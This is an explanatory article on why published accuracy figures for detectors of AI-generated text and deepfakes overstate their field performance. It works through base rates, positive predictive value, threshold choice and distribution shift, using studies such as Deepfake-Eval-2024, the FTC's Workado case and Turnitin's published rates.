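# Why published detection accuracies overstate field performance, and what that implies for safety evaluation reports

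## What does a detector's accuracy figure measure?

Detectors of AI-generated content score how likely it is that an AI system made a finished text, image, recording or video. Demand grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Universities use detectors to check student essays, publishers and review sites use them to screen submissions, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated. Companies and academics who build detectors usually publish an accuracy figure from their own tests, often above 95%. Users and independent testers have often got much worse results on their own material, although some commercial products have performed well. Much of the disagreement stems from what the published figure counts.

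Text detectors work in two main ways. One relies on predictability. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, so it can also measure how surprising an existing text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ words is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

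Machine-written prose tends to have low perplexity, because a model produced it by picking likely words. Binoculars, a widely tested open-source detector, refines the idea by comparing the scores of two related models. But people write predictable prose too. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points to people writing in a second language, who may use a narrower vocabulary, and to technical fields with standard phrasing.

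The other kind of detector is a classifier that its developers train on labelled examples. They collect human-written and machine-written texts, feed them to a neural network and adjust the network until its output matches the labels. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company of that name trains its commercial detector this way, using a database of roughly 28 million documents, more than half of them news articles. Pangram, a rival product, is also a trained classifier, and so are most detectors of images, audio and video.

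### Four outcomes and a threshold

A score becomes a verdict only when somebody picks a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. Each item in a test then ends up as one of four things: an AI-generated item that the detector flags (a true positive, TP), an AI-generated item that it lets through (a false negative, FN), a human-made item that it flags (a false positive, FP), or a human-made item that it lets through (a true negative, TN). Three rates follow from the counts:

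$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. Accuracy is the share of all items, AI-generated and human-made, that it classifies correctly.

Developers often set the threshold using only human writing. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-supplied ideas in long documents, describes scoring 80,000 human documents and setting the threshold at the score that 99% of them stay below. This gives an FPR of 1% on similar documents, but the rate may differ on other kinds, so the IdeaLens team measured it again in every test.

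Raising the threshold can lower both the FPR and the TPR but can't raise either. How much the TPR falls varies a lot. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh text, a trained classifier with its threshold at 0.5 wrongly flagged 9.5% of human passages. A stricter threshold cut that to 1.3%. The TPR fell only from 99.3% to 95.6% on machine text like that in the training data, but from 78% to 33% on text from KazLLM, a Kazakh language model. The same classifier's TPR could therefore be reported as 99.3% or 33%, depending on the threshold and the machine text used in the test.

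To get around the choice of threshold, many papers report the AUROC (some write AUC). This is the chance that a random AI-generated item scores higher than a random human-made one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{AI}} > s_{\text{human}})$$

A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every machine-written passage above every human one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure whether the threshold is well placed, which can matter a lot. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four language models. One of them, Originality.ai, had an AUROC of 0.9999 at separating excerpts from human novels from matching excerpts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Yet with the threshold at 0.5, it missed 37% of that model's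 passages across all genres. Many of the machine-written novel excerpts had low scores, but the human ones scored even lower. With the threshold at 0.0032, Originality.ai missed only 0.2% of the machine-written novel excerpts. But Jabarian and Imas found that threshold by searching the same labelled passages on which they then counted the errors, and a user has no such labels.

Some detectors are much less sensitive to the choice of threshold. In the same test, Pangram's FPR stayed at or below 0.1% at each of five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and the detector never missed more than 4% of any model's passages.

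### One detector, many accuracies

Accuracy also depends on something outside the detector altogether, namely the base rate: the share of all checked items that really are AI-generated. If $b$ is the base rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b)(1-\text{FPR})$$

Published tests tend to use a base rate of one half. Adam and colleagues compared detectors on 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts per genre, and *READER* (2026), a paper on another text detector, cites its evenly split test set as the reason for reporting accuracy. In the GPTZero paper's results, Binoculars caught 41.9% of the AI-written essays with its threshold set for an FPR of 1%, for an accuracy of 70.5%. If 2% of the essays were AI-written instead of half, the same detector with the same threshold would have an accuracy of 97.9%, slightly below the 98% that a program would score by never flagging anything.

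A detector's error rate depends on the kind of item as well as the mix. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports results on 10-token passages for detectors with thresholds meant to give 5% false positives on 200-token passages (tokens are words or pieces of words). Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of the 10-token passages, while a simpler predictability detector wrongly flagged 1%. Users therefore cannot tell whether short texts will raise or lower a detector's false positive rate without testing that detector.

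### What a flag is worth

A teacher looking at a flagged essay does not need to know how often the detector catches AI essays. The teacher needs to know how often a flagged essay is an AI essay. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged items that the detector rightly flagged. Bayes' rule connects it to the published rates. The probability that an essay is AI-generated, given a flag, equals the probability that it is both AI-generated and flagged, divided by the probability of a flag from any source:

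$$\text{PPV} = \Pr(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b \cdot \text{TPR}}{b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 1%, roughly what the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin has stated for its own, and it checks 10,000 essays. If 10% are AI-generated, it flags 850 of those 1,000 and 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so about 90% of its flags are right. If only 2% are AI-generated, it flags 170 of those 200 and 98 of the 9,800 human essays, so about 63% of its flags are right. If the share is still 2% but the FPR on these students' writing is really 5%, it flags 490 human essays instead of 98, and only about 26% of its flags are right.

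| Base rate | FPR | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4,250 | 50 | 99% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 850 | 90 | 90% | 97.6% |
| 2% | 1% | 170 | 98 | 63% | 98.7% |
| 2% | 5% | 170 | 490 | 26% | 94.8% |

Across the first three rows, accuracy rises while flags become less reliable. In the last row, the detector is almost 95% accurate, but about three out of four of its accusations would be false.

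At low base rates, a detector's positive predictive value (PPV) depends more on its false positive rate (FPR) than on the share of AI essays it catches. If 2% of essays are AI-written and the FPR is 1%, catching every AI essay would raise the PPV only from 63% to 67%. Halving the FPR instead would raise it to 78%.

Base rates in practice are now often higher than 2%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports that GPTZero, run on applications to an American master's programme in public policy, flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle. Where AI use is that common, most flags will be right even with a mediocre FPR. Flags are most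 likely to fall on honest writers in groups where few people cheat.

### Why nobody can simply look up field performance

Field performance is how often a detector is right on the material it is actually used on. Calculating it requires knowing who or what wrote each item, which nobody knows for most submitted work. A lecturer whose detector flags 12 of 200 essays has no list of true authors to check the results against.

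Researchers can partly get around this problem by testing detectors on old writing. Isley and colleagues had applications going back to 2020. They treated every essay from the three older cycles as human, since the last of those cycles closed one day after ChatGPT's release. GPTZero's strictest label wrongly flagged 0.8% of those applicants, and Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged 0.3%. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" and lower-confidence labels, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Because these are real admissions essays, the figures come close to a true false positive rate in the field. If the 0.8% rate still held in 2025, false alarms made up less than one percentage point of the 56% flagged, and at least 98% of the flags were right.

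Testing a detector on old writing doesn't measure how much AI text it misses, and Isley and colleagues say they could not estimate this from their data. Experienced readers can't provide a reliable estimate either. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays for likely AI authorship, and their ratings reached an AUROC of only 0.70 when GPTZero's verdicts were taken as the truth.

False positives are harder to measure in recent writing, because some of it may have been written with AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 journal abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither detector flagged any. On 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Karr and colleagues don't call these false positives, because some of the scholars may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent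 chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or Pangram may err more often on theology. Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which counts against the second explanation, but human prose in the field may have changed since then.

The share of flagged items is not the base rate either. It mixes right and wrong flags:

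$$\text{share flagged} = b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

In the last row of the table above, the detector flags 6.6% of essays when only 2% are AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues corrected for this kind of discrepancy in their study of the web. They estimated the false positive rate from pages that crawlers had saved before 2022, with separate estimates for different languages, lengths and types of site. They took the miss rate from labelled benchmarks (fixed collections of items of known origin). Their correction is unusually careful, but it still depends on AI text in the benchmarks being about as easy to detect as AI text on the web.

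### Three different gaps

When people complain that a detector does worse than its published accuracy, they may be talking about any of three problems.

Sometimes the figure is wrong because the test was flawed, and a clean repeat on the same kind of material would give a lower number. Adam and colleagues show an example from a dataset of scientific papers in which the human text is all lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text has normal capitals and spacing. A classifier could do very well on such data by detecting stray spaces.

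In other cases the figure is right, but it was measured on different material from what the detector is used on. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five classifiers on each of two collections of questions and answers, one with answers from ChatGPT and the other from Mistral-7B, a smaller open model. Every classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on unseen texts from the collection it had trained on, and did worse on the other collection. Statisticians call this difference between training and test material "distribution shift". Adam and colleagues, who have a product to sell, concede that results on familiar data are "overly optimistic".

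There is a mathematical reason why an accuracy can never belong to a detector alone. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability that a human source produces text $x$, and $P_A(x)$ the probability that an AI source does. Schnell sets out the standard result that, with both sources equally common, even an ideal detector must have an average error of at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x),\, P_A(x)\}$$

The sum is the overlap between the two sources. It depends on which people and which AI models did the writing, and improving the detector can't shrink it. A detector that separates ChatGPT's answers from Reddit users' answers almost perfectly may therefore be much less accurate on polished academic prose, where the overlap could be larger.

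The remaining gap arises when a figure is correct and was measured on the right material, but doesn't measure what the user needs to know. A teacher who reads an accuracy of 98.7% as the chance that a flagged student cheated is confusing accuracy with positive predictive value. Users can misread the score on the screen in a similar way. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score on a scale of 100.

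The definition of "AI-generated" can also differ between the test and the user's rules. Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the wording of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram then flagged 64% of them. If the user's rules ban all AI help, those flags are correct and the detector missed 36% of the abstracts, but if the rules permit language editing, every flag is a false positive.

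Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the definition matters. They had 99 people write in an editor that logged every keystroke and every request to an AI model, which produced 362 usable texts with a record of how each was written. They scored detectors by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines TPR and positive predictive value. Pangram scored 0.93 and GPTZero 0.91 at detecting whether a machine had written most of a document. For single sentences, the scores were 0.85 and 0.87. Dycke and colleagues then counted a machine-written sentence as a violation only if the writer had asked for more than language polishing, as many university policies do. On the same texts, Pangram's F1 fell to 0.25 and GPTZero's to 0.26. F1 fell partly because fewer sentences counted as violations, but this does not explain why the FPR rose from 34% to 60% for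 Pangram and from 18% to 54% for GPTZero. A cleaner or larger test of the original kind would not have revealed this problem, because the finished text does not record what the writer asked the model to do.

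## How large is the gap between published and independent results?

Measuring the gap properly requires running the same detector on both the test data behind its published figure and material that people encounter in practice. Few researchers do both. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did so for nine open-source detectors of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos generated or altered with AI.

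### Deepfakes from social media

The team collected its material from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where people could submit suspicious items for checking, and from posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. Journalists and fact-checkers started using the website in April 2024, and the general public in September. After removing duplicates and any image or video without a realistic face, the team had 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven labellers sorted these into real and fake by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs such as lips that don't quite match the words. They left out items they could not classify.

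The team then picked three detectors for each medium and ran each one on both the test data from its original paper and the new set.

| Detector | Medium | AUROC, original test data | AUROC, new set | Fall | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 34% | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 43% | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 46% | 0.56 |
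| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 57% | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 46% | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 42% | 0.92 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 40% | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 47% | 0.56 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 46% | 0.73 |

A 45% fall in AUROC understates the loss, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that drops from 1.00 to 0.50 has lost all of its advantage over guessing, and the three image detectors lost about 92% of theirs. AASIST ended up below 0.5, which means it gave real speech the higher score slightly more often than fake speech. P3 flagged every audio clip. UFD flagged 99.9% of the fake images and 99% of the real ones, and still had an accuracy of 63% because 61% of the images were fake.

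The abstract of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* reports average performance falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The paper's table supports the audio and image figures but gives about 41% for video, and the latest version still has 50% in the abstract. The text also gives 0.58 as the best AUROC of any open-source detector, although GenConViT's is 0.63, and it reports an average gain of 57.6% from retraining the video detectors, where the table gives 27%. All three statements would be roughly right if GenConViT's AUROC were 0.37, the value (1 minus 0.63) that results from reversing the detector's scores. Most likely the team corrected the table but forgot to update the text. Either way, 41% is the figure to use for video.

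The team trained each detector further on 60% of the new set and tested it on the remaining 40%. All three audio detectors recovered most of their loss. GenConViT recovered a good part of its loss, while Styleflow, UFD and DistilDIRE barely improved. NPR's result is uncertain because the paper's supplement gives 0.55 instead of 0.73. So for audio, at least, much of the problem was the original training data, and more suitable examples largely fixed it.

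Chandra and colleagues also examined the errors by hand. GenConViT and FTCN were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Retraining cut that difference to 5%. Videos that mixed real and fake faces lowered accuracy by 31%. Even the retrained audio detectors did 18% worse with background music, a common trick among deepfake makers.

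The best commercial products did better. The team tested 22 models from seven companies, including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop, without prior access to the data. The best video model was right on 78% of items and the best audio model on 89%. The best image model by AUROC was right on 82%, while another with a slightly lower AUROC reached 86%. Of the items the 82% model flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. These are the top results from six to eight models per medium, and in video the others were much weaker. The second-best video model had an accuracy of 66% and the third 59%, no better than the 60% of GenConViT, which is free to download. Contracts kept the team from naming the models, so a buyer can't tell which company's product came first.

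People often brought an item to TrueMedia.org because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so the set contains more hard cases than a random sample of social media would. A platform that scans every upload would probably see higher accuracies. The audio figures, however, are biased upward. When labellers couldn't tell from sources whether a voice was synthetic or a skilled impersonator's, they marked it as fake only if something in it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. This rule made fakes that fool detectors less likely to be labelled fake, which may explain some of audio's lead over video and images.

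Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained people would be right at least 90% of the time, because on a second look their labellers disagreed about fewer than 10% of items. This is a shaky basis for comparing people with detectors, since two labellers can agree and both be wrong, and the labellers could look up where a clip came from while the detectors had only the file.

### Face swaps in altered conditions

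Material from social media differs from academic test data in many ways at once. The forgery methods are newer, and the files have been repeatedly compressed and resized. Pirogov and Artemev (2025) could examine these factors separately in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* because they made the fakes themselves. They used two popular face-swapping programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, to make more than 500,000 fake images from three public photograph collections, and tested six open-source detectors.

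On the unaltered SimSwap images, the six detectors had overall AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.96. Three scored below 0.6 on these images, and four did on the Inswapper images. AUROC depended as much on the choice of photographs as on the choice of detector. One detector, MAT, had an AUROC of 0.99 on everyday faces and 0.49 on high-resolution celebrity portraits, although the same program made both sets of fakes. A paper that used only the everyday faces could have reported MAT as nearly perfect.

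SBI, the best of the six detectors on SimSwap, fell from 0.96 to 0.86 when Pirogov and Artemev compressed the fakes as medium-quality JPEG files, and to 0.39 when they shrank them to 128 pixels. But they altered only the fakes, so detectors could use compression itself as a clue. They note that some seemed to do so, and MAT's AUROC on the everyday faces rose from 0.99 to 1.00 after compression. On a real platform, genuine photographs are compressed and shrunk too. These results show that the detectors are unstable, but they don't give an error rate for any actual use.

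The results on unaltered images don't have that problem, but they are still poor. Even SBI, with its AUROC of 0.96, had an accuracy of only 70% at the usual threshold of 0.5. Both authors work for Sumsub, which sells identity checks and has something to gain from showing that free detectors fail, and they didn't test any commercial products.

### A detector sold as 98% accurate

For text, the best-documented gap comes from a legal case. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a text detector to marketers, students and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against the company in 2025. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), Workado had neither built nor trained the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it on research abstracts,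 half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% was its accuracy on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose, sometimes from models other than ChatGPT, and the company had never tested the detector on such material.

The students also published results for non-academic text, where their model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written items. The FTC publicized the second figure when it announced the case in April 2025, giving 53% as the product's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official said that the detector did no better than a coin toss. The complaint makes that comparison only for spotting AI-written text, and its figures are evidence against the broader claim. It gives 53.2% as the true positive rate, the share of AI text caught, and 74.5% as the overall accuracy. If both figures come from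 one test split evenly between AI and human text, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the human writing, whereas a coin toss would flag about half.

The gap is therefore about 24 percentage points of accuracy, not 45. That is still large, and the advertisement was just as misleading. The "independent testing" in the FTC's announcement was independent only of Workado, since the model's own makers did it. The lower figure appeared in the same place as the higher one, so anyone at the company could have read it.

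The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, by the law firm FKKS, dates the final order to 28 August 2025. Under the order, as the FTC describes it, Workado may advertise how well an AI-content detector works only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. The company must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC notice that put the draft order out for public comment, adds that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness" and that Workado must describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. The order covers detectors of AI-made text, images and video and runs for 20 years. None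 of the published terms sets a minimum accuracy or prescribes a test, and the order binds only Workado.

OpenAI's own text classifier, released in January 2023, is often mentioned alongside this case, but OpenAI published poor figures for it from the start. On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, citing its low accuracy. The withdrawal concerns one early product that OpenAI had called unreliable at launch, though critics sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can detect AI text.

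### Commercial text detectors that held up

In the University of Chicago study cited in the previous section, Jabarian and Imas found much smaller errors. They used 1,992 human passages: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average length ranged from 80 words for the Amazon reviews to 967 for the novel excerpts. For each passage, they had four models current in 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart of similar content and length. The results below use a threshold of 0.5 for every detector.

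| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

Someone who tried only Pangram would conclude that AI detection is nearly solved, but they would conclude that it is worthless if they tried only the last detector, a free classifier trained on the output of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model.

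The vendors' own claims are slightly higher still. Karr and colleagues list Pangram's announced accuracy of 99.98% on AI-generated text and GPTZero's claims of 99.39% in its paper and 99.76% in a blog post, the latter with a false positive rate of 0.08%. In the Chicago data, GPTZero's accuracy on an even mix of human and AI text would be between 98.2% and 99.5%, depending on the AI model, which is within about a point and a half of its claims. For a user who checks thousands of texts, the ratio of the error rates matters more than this difference in accuracy, and the ratios are large. GPTZero's false positive rate was about nine times the advertised 0.08%, and Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI passages, where its announcement implies 0.02%. Some of this comes from differences in test material, product versions and perhaps thresholds.

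The detectors performed worse on disguised or very short passages. Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites machine text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, and Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages but missed slightly more of the shorter ones. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages that short.

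Detectors use different scales, so a comparison at 0.5 may favour one over another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose what they call policy caps. An institution first decides how many false accusations it will tolerate, for instance one in 200 human texts. It then sets each detector's threshold so that the false positive rate on a relevant sample stays within that cap, and compares how much AI text each one misses. In symbols, for a cap $\alpha$ and thresholds $\tau$, the figure to compare is

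$$\min_{\tau}\ \text{FNR}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(\tau) \le \alpha$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of AI texts missed, or 1 minus the true positive rate. With a cap of 1%, all three commercial detectors did well. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its ability to catch AI text. Its miss rate was still around 1% for most of the AI models with a cap of 0.01%.

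A sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test a false positive cap of 0.01%. One false positive would be a rate of 0.05%, so a detector can meet the cap only by making none. Even then, its true false positive rate on similar passages could be about 0.15%.

The study has other limits. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds for the caps using the same passages they used for scoring. The human texts all date from before 2020, include no student essays, and come from public datasets that a detector's developers may have used for training. The AI texts are entirely AI-written, so the study doesn't cover human drafts that a model polished. Both researchers declare no financial interest in the outcome, and the university and Google Cloud funded their work.

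Later tests by other researchers mostly support this ranking. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of what AI search engines cite, Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent AI models. With samples this small, error rates of 1% could easily go unnoticed. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven text detectors by their accuracy at a fixed threshold. Pangram came first with 0.982, followed by GPTZero with 0.909 and Originality.ai with 0.897, level with a free detector called ImBD. GPTZero's result is about eight points below the figure in its own paper, a much wider gap than in Chicago. Pangram and GPTZero also rarely gave their "AI" label to human writing in the older admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied.

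### Medium, product and date

The gap is smallest when one of the better commercial detectors is used on text written entirely by an AI model. Even then, GPTZero's gap ranged from under two percentage points in the Chicago data to about eight in the ranking of seven detectors. The gap is much larger for free deepfake detectors in every medium. Chandra and colleagues found the smallest average fall for video, but the best commercial model also did worst on video. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 video detectors on newly generated videos of people, and their average AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.69, depending on which set of real videos was used for comparison. Heavy compression lowered the averages to between 0.45 and 0.61.

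A company's test of its own product shows how much detection results depend on the benchmark. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) evaluated the detector sold by their firm, BitMind. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.9% of the fakes in GenImage, an academic collection of AI-generated images, but 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. A vendor could have published only the GenImage result. The AUROCs for the three sets were 0.9999, 0.915 and 0.822. On the 2024 material, the detector therefore equals or slightly beats the best commercial models that Chandra and colleagues tested, yet it would still miss about three in four fake videos at the 1% false positive rate.

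The best commercial product beat every unmodified free detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024, in the Chicago study and in the ranking of seven text detectors. Weaker commercial products did not always do so, and a company's score in one test is a poor predictor of its score in the next. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on real political deepfakes, and Reality Defender came first with 93.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.96. Reality Defender also supplied models for Deepfake-Eval-2024, where no company's models reached 90% accuracy. The two tests used different fakes and may have used different versions of the company's models.

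The date of a test matters because detectors and AI models both keep changing. The commercial results in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are for products as they stood in December 2024, and the Chicago study used AI models that their makers have since replaced. Newer tests of Pangram are mixed. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), version 4.1 scored between 96% and 100% in the three kinds of cases where its definition of AI editing matched the benchmark's. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested it on a harder task, using scientific abstracts rewritten by various versions of AI models, along with 5,000 human ones. Pangram's claim that it rarely flags human writing held up far better here than its claim that it catches AI text. It wrongly flagged only one human abstract (a false positive rate of 0.02%), but it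 labelled 26.5% of the rewritten social science abstracts and 45.2% of those in the health sciences as fully human. The share it missed depended strongly on which model version had done the rewriting.

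## What happens when detectors judge student work?

Turnitin's detector, which the Chicago study did not test, is probably the one that matters most for student essays. The company launched it in April 2023 as part of its plagiarism-checking software. In a white paper, Turnitin (2024) reports that 16,000 institutions are customers and that it had checked more than 250 million papers for AI writing by June 2024. At that volume, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point could mean up to 2.5 million more wrongly flagged papers.

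### What Turnitin claims

Turnitin says on its current help page that its false positive rate is "under 1% for documents with over 20% of AI writing". The company means that fewer than one in 100 fully human papers get a score above 20%. The score is the share of a paper's sentences that the detector labels as AI, not the share that AI wrote, which is zero in a false positive. Instructors see only an asterisk for scores from 1% to 19%, and the detector doesn't process English papers with fewer than 300 words of prose.

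The evidence for Turnitin's advertised false positive rate of under 1% comes from student papers written before 2019. The 2024 version of its detector wrongly flagged 0.51% of 719,877 such papers, or about 3,700, and the previous version flagged 0.70%. Sampling error is negligible with so many papers, but today's students may write differently from those of 2018, and some groups of students may have much higher rates than the average. On about 9,000 essays from three public collections, the 2024 version's false positive rate was about 0.87%, 1.7 times its rate on Turnitin's own archive. The previous version's rate on those essays was about 1.3%, above the advertised limit.

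Turnitin declines to publish an accuracy figure because accuracy depends too much on the mix of papers in the test. It instead reports the true positive rate, which was 91% on a mixed set of 2,970 documents. The rate was 77% for text from GPT-4 and 78% for AI text that a paraphrasing tool had altered.

Turnitin introduced some of the product's restrictions because the detector did worse in use than in the laboratory. Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that "real-world use is yielding different results from our lab". Further tests on 800,000 old papers showed more false positives among papers with scores below 20%, and the company also saw more in opening and closing sentences. It added the asterisk, raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 and changed how it scores the start and end of a paper. Instructors could still see the less reliable low scores until July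 2024, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*. Withholding weak results is sensible, but it means the 1% claim doesn't cover the scores below 20% that instructors saw before then.

Turnitin has also published two sentence-level false positive rates, about 4% in 2023 and 0.33% in 2024, which measure different things. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* explains that the 4% is the share of highlighted sentences that a person wrote, or 1 minus the positive predictive value. The 0.33% is the share of sentences in fully human papers that the detector highlights, which is a false positive rate in the usual sense. Neither figure helps a student with a flagged paper much. The 4% is an average over all highlighted sentences, and 54% of the wrongly highlighted ones were right next to AI-written text. If a student wrote the whole paper,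 every highlighted sentence in it is an error.

The 2024 figures also come from an older version of the detector. Turnitin updated the English detector in August and October 2025 and in February and October 2026. In the release notes for two of these updates, Turnitin promises better detection with "a low false positive rate" but gives no number. The company says it tests every new version on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT to confirm that the false positive rate stays under 1%.

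### What universities reported

Washington State University cancelled its subscription to Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Its vice provost, Davis (2026), told instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* that the detector had analysed 148,547 assessments in the autumn term of 2024. Davis wrote that even at a false positive rate of 1%, it had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly.

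Nobody counted those 1,485 papers. Davis multiplied the total by 1%, which assumes that students wrote every paper without AI. Some surely did not. Turnitin (2026) reports that about 15% of essays since October 2025 have scored above 80% for AI writing, up from 3% at the launch. But allowing for AI-written papers changes the estimate less than the choice of false positive rate does:

| Assumed FPR | Wrong flags if all papers are human | Wrong flags if 15% are AI-written |
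|---|---|---|
| 0.51% | 758 | 644 |
| 1% | 1,485 | 1,263 |
| 2% | 2,971 | 2,525 |

Davis cites a law library's guide that puts Turnitin's claimed false positive rate at 1% to 2%, while Turnitin's pages put it below 1%. Turnitin's release notes list no change to the English detector between July 2024 and August 2025, so the 0.51% in the first row is its result for the version in use that term. Davis doesn't say how many papers Turnitin flagged in total, so readers can't calculate what share of the flags were wrong. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) recounts that Vanderbilt University, when it dropped the tool in 2023, also multiplied its number of papers by the false positive rate, and got 750 from 75,000 papers at 1%.

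Davis's other figure comes from the university's academic integrity hearings. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. University policy did not allow a case to rest on a detector alone, so these cases would have failed whether or not the student had used AI. The 33% therefore measures how often accusers brought no other evidence to a hearing. It can't be used to estimate the detector's error rate, because some of these students may have cheated and some students in the other cases may have been innocent.

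In the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, instructors objected that they had lost the tool mid-semester without being consulted. They said the university had already banned the misuse Davis complained of, and that some of them used a flag only as a reason to compare a paper with the student's earlier writing. They asked what data supported Davis's reference to "growing distress and anger" among students, and how representative those data were. They also expected more work, especially in online courses that can't easily switch to classroom exams, at a time when the university was buying AI products and encouraging people to use them.

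The reply conceded that faculty should have had more notice and attributed the timing to the subscription's renewal date. It called the student complaints concerning but gave no numbers. It also said that faculty generally don't rely on a detector alone. This can be true even though a third of the AI hearings failed because faculty had relied on one alone, since hearings are probably a small and unusual sample of what instructors do.

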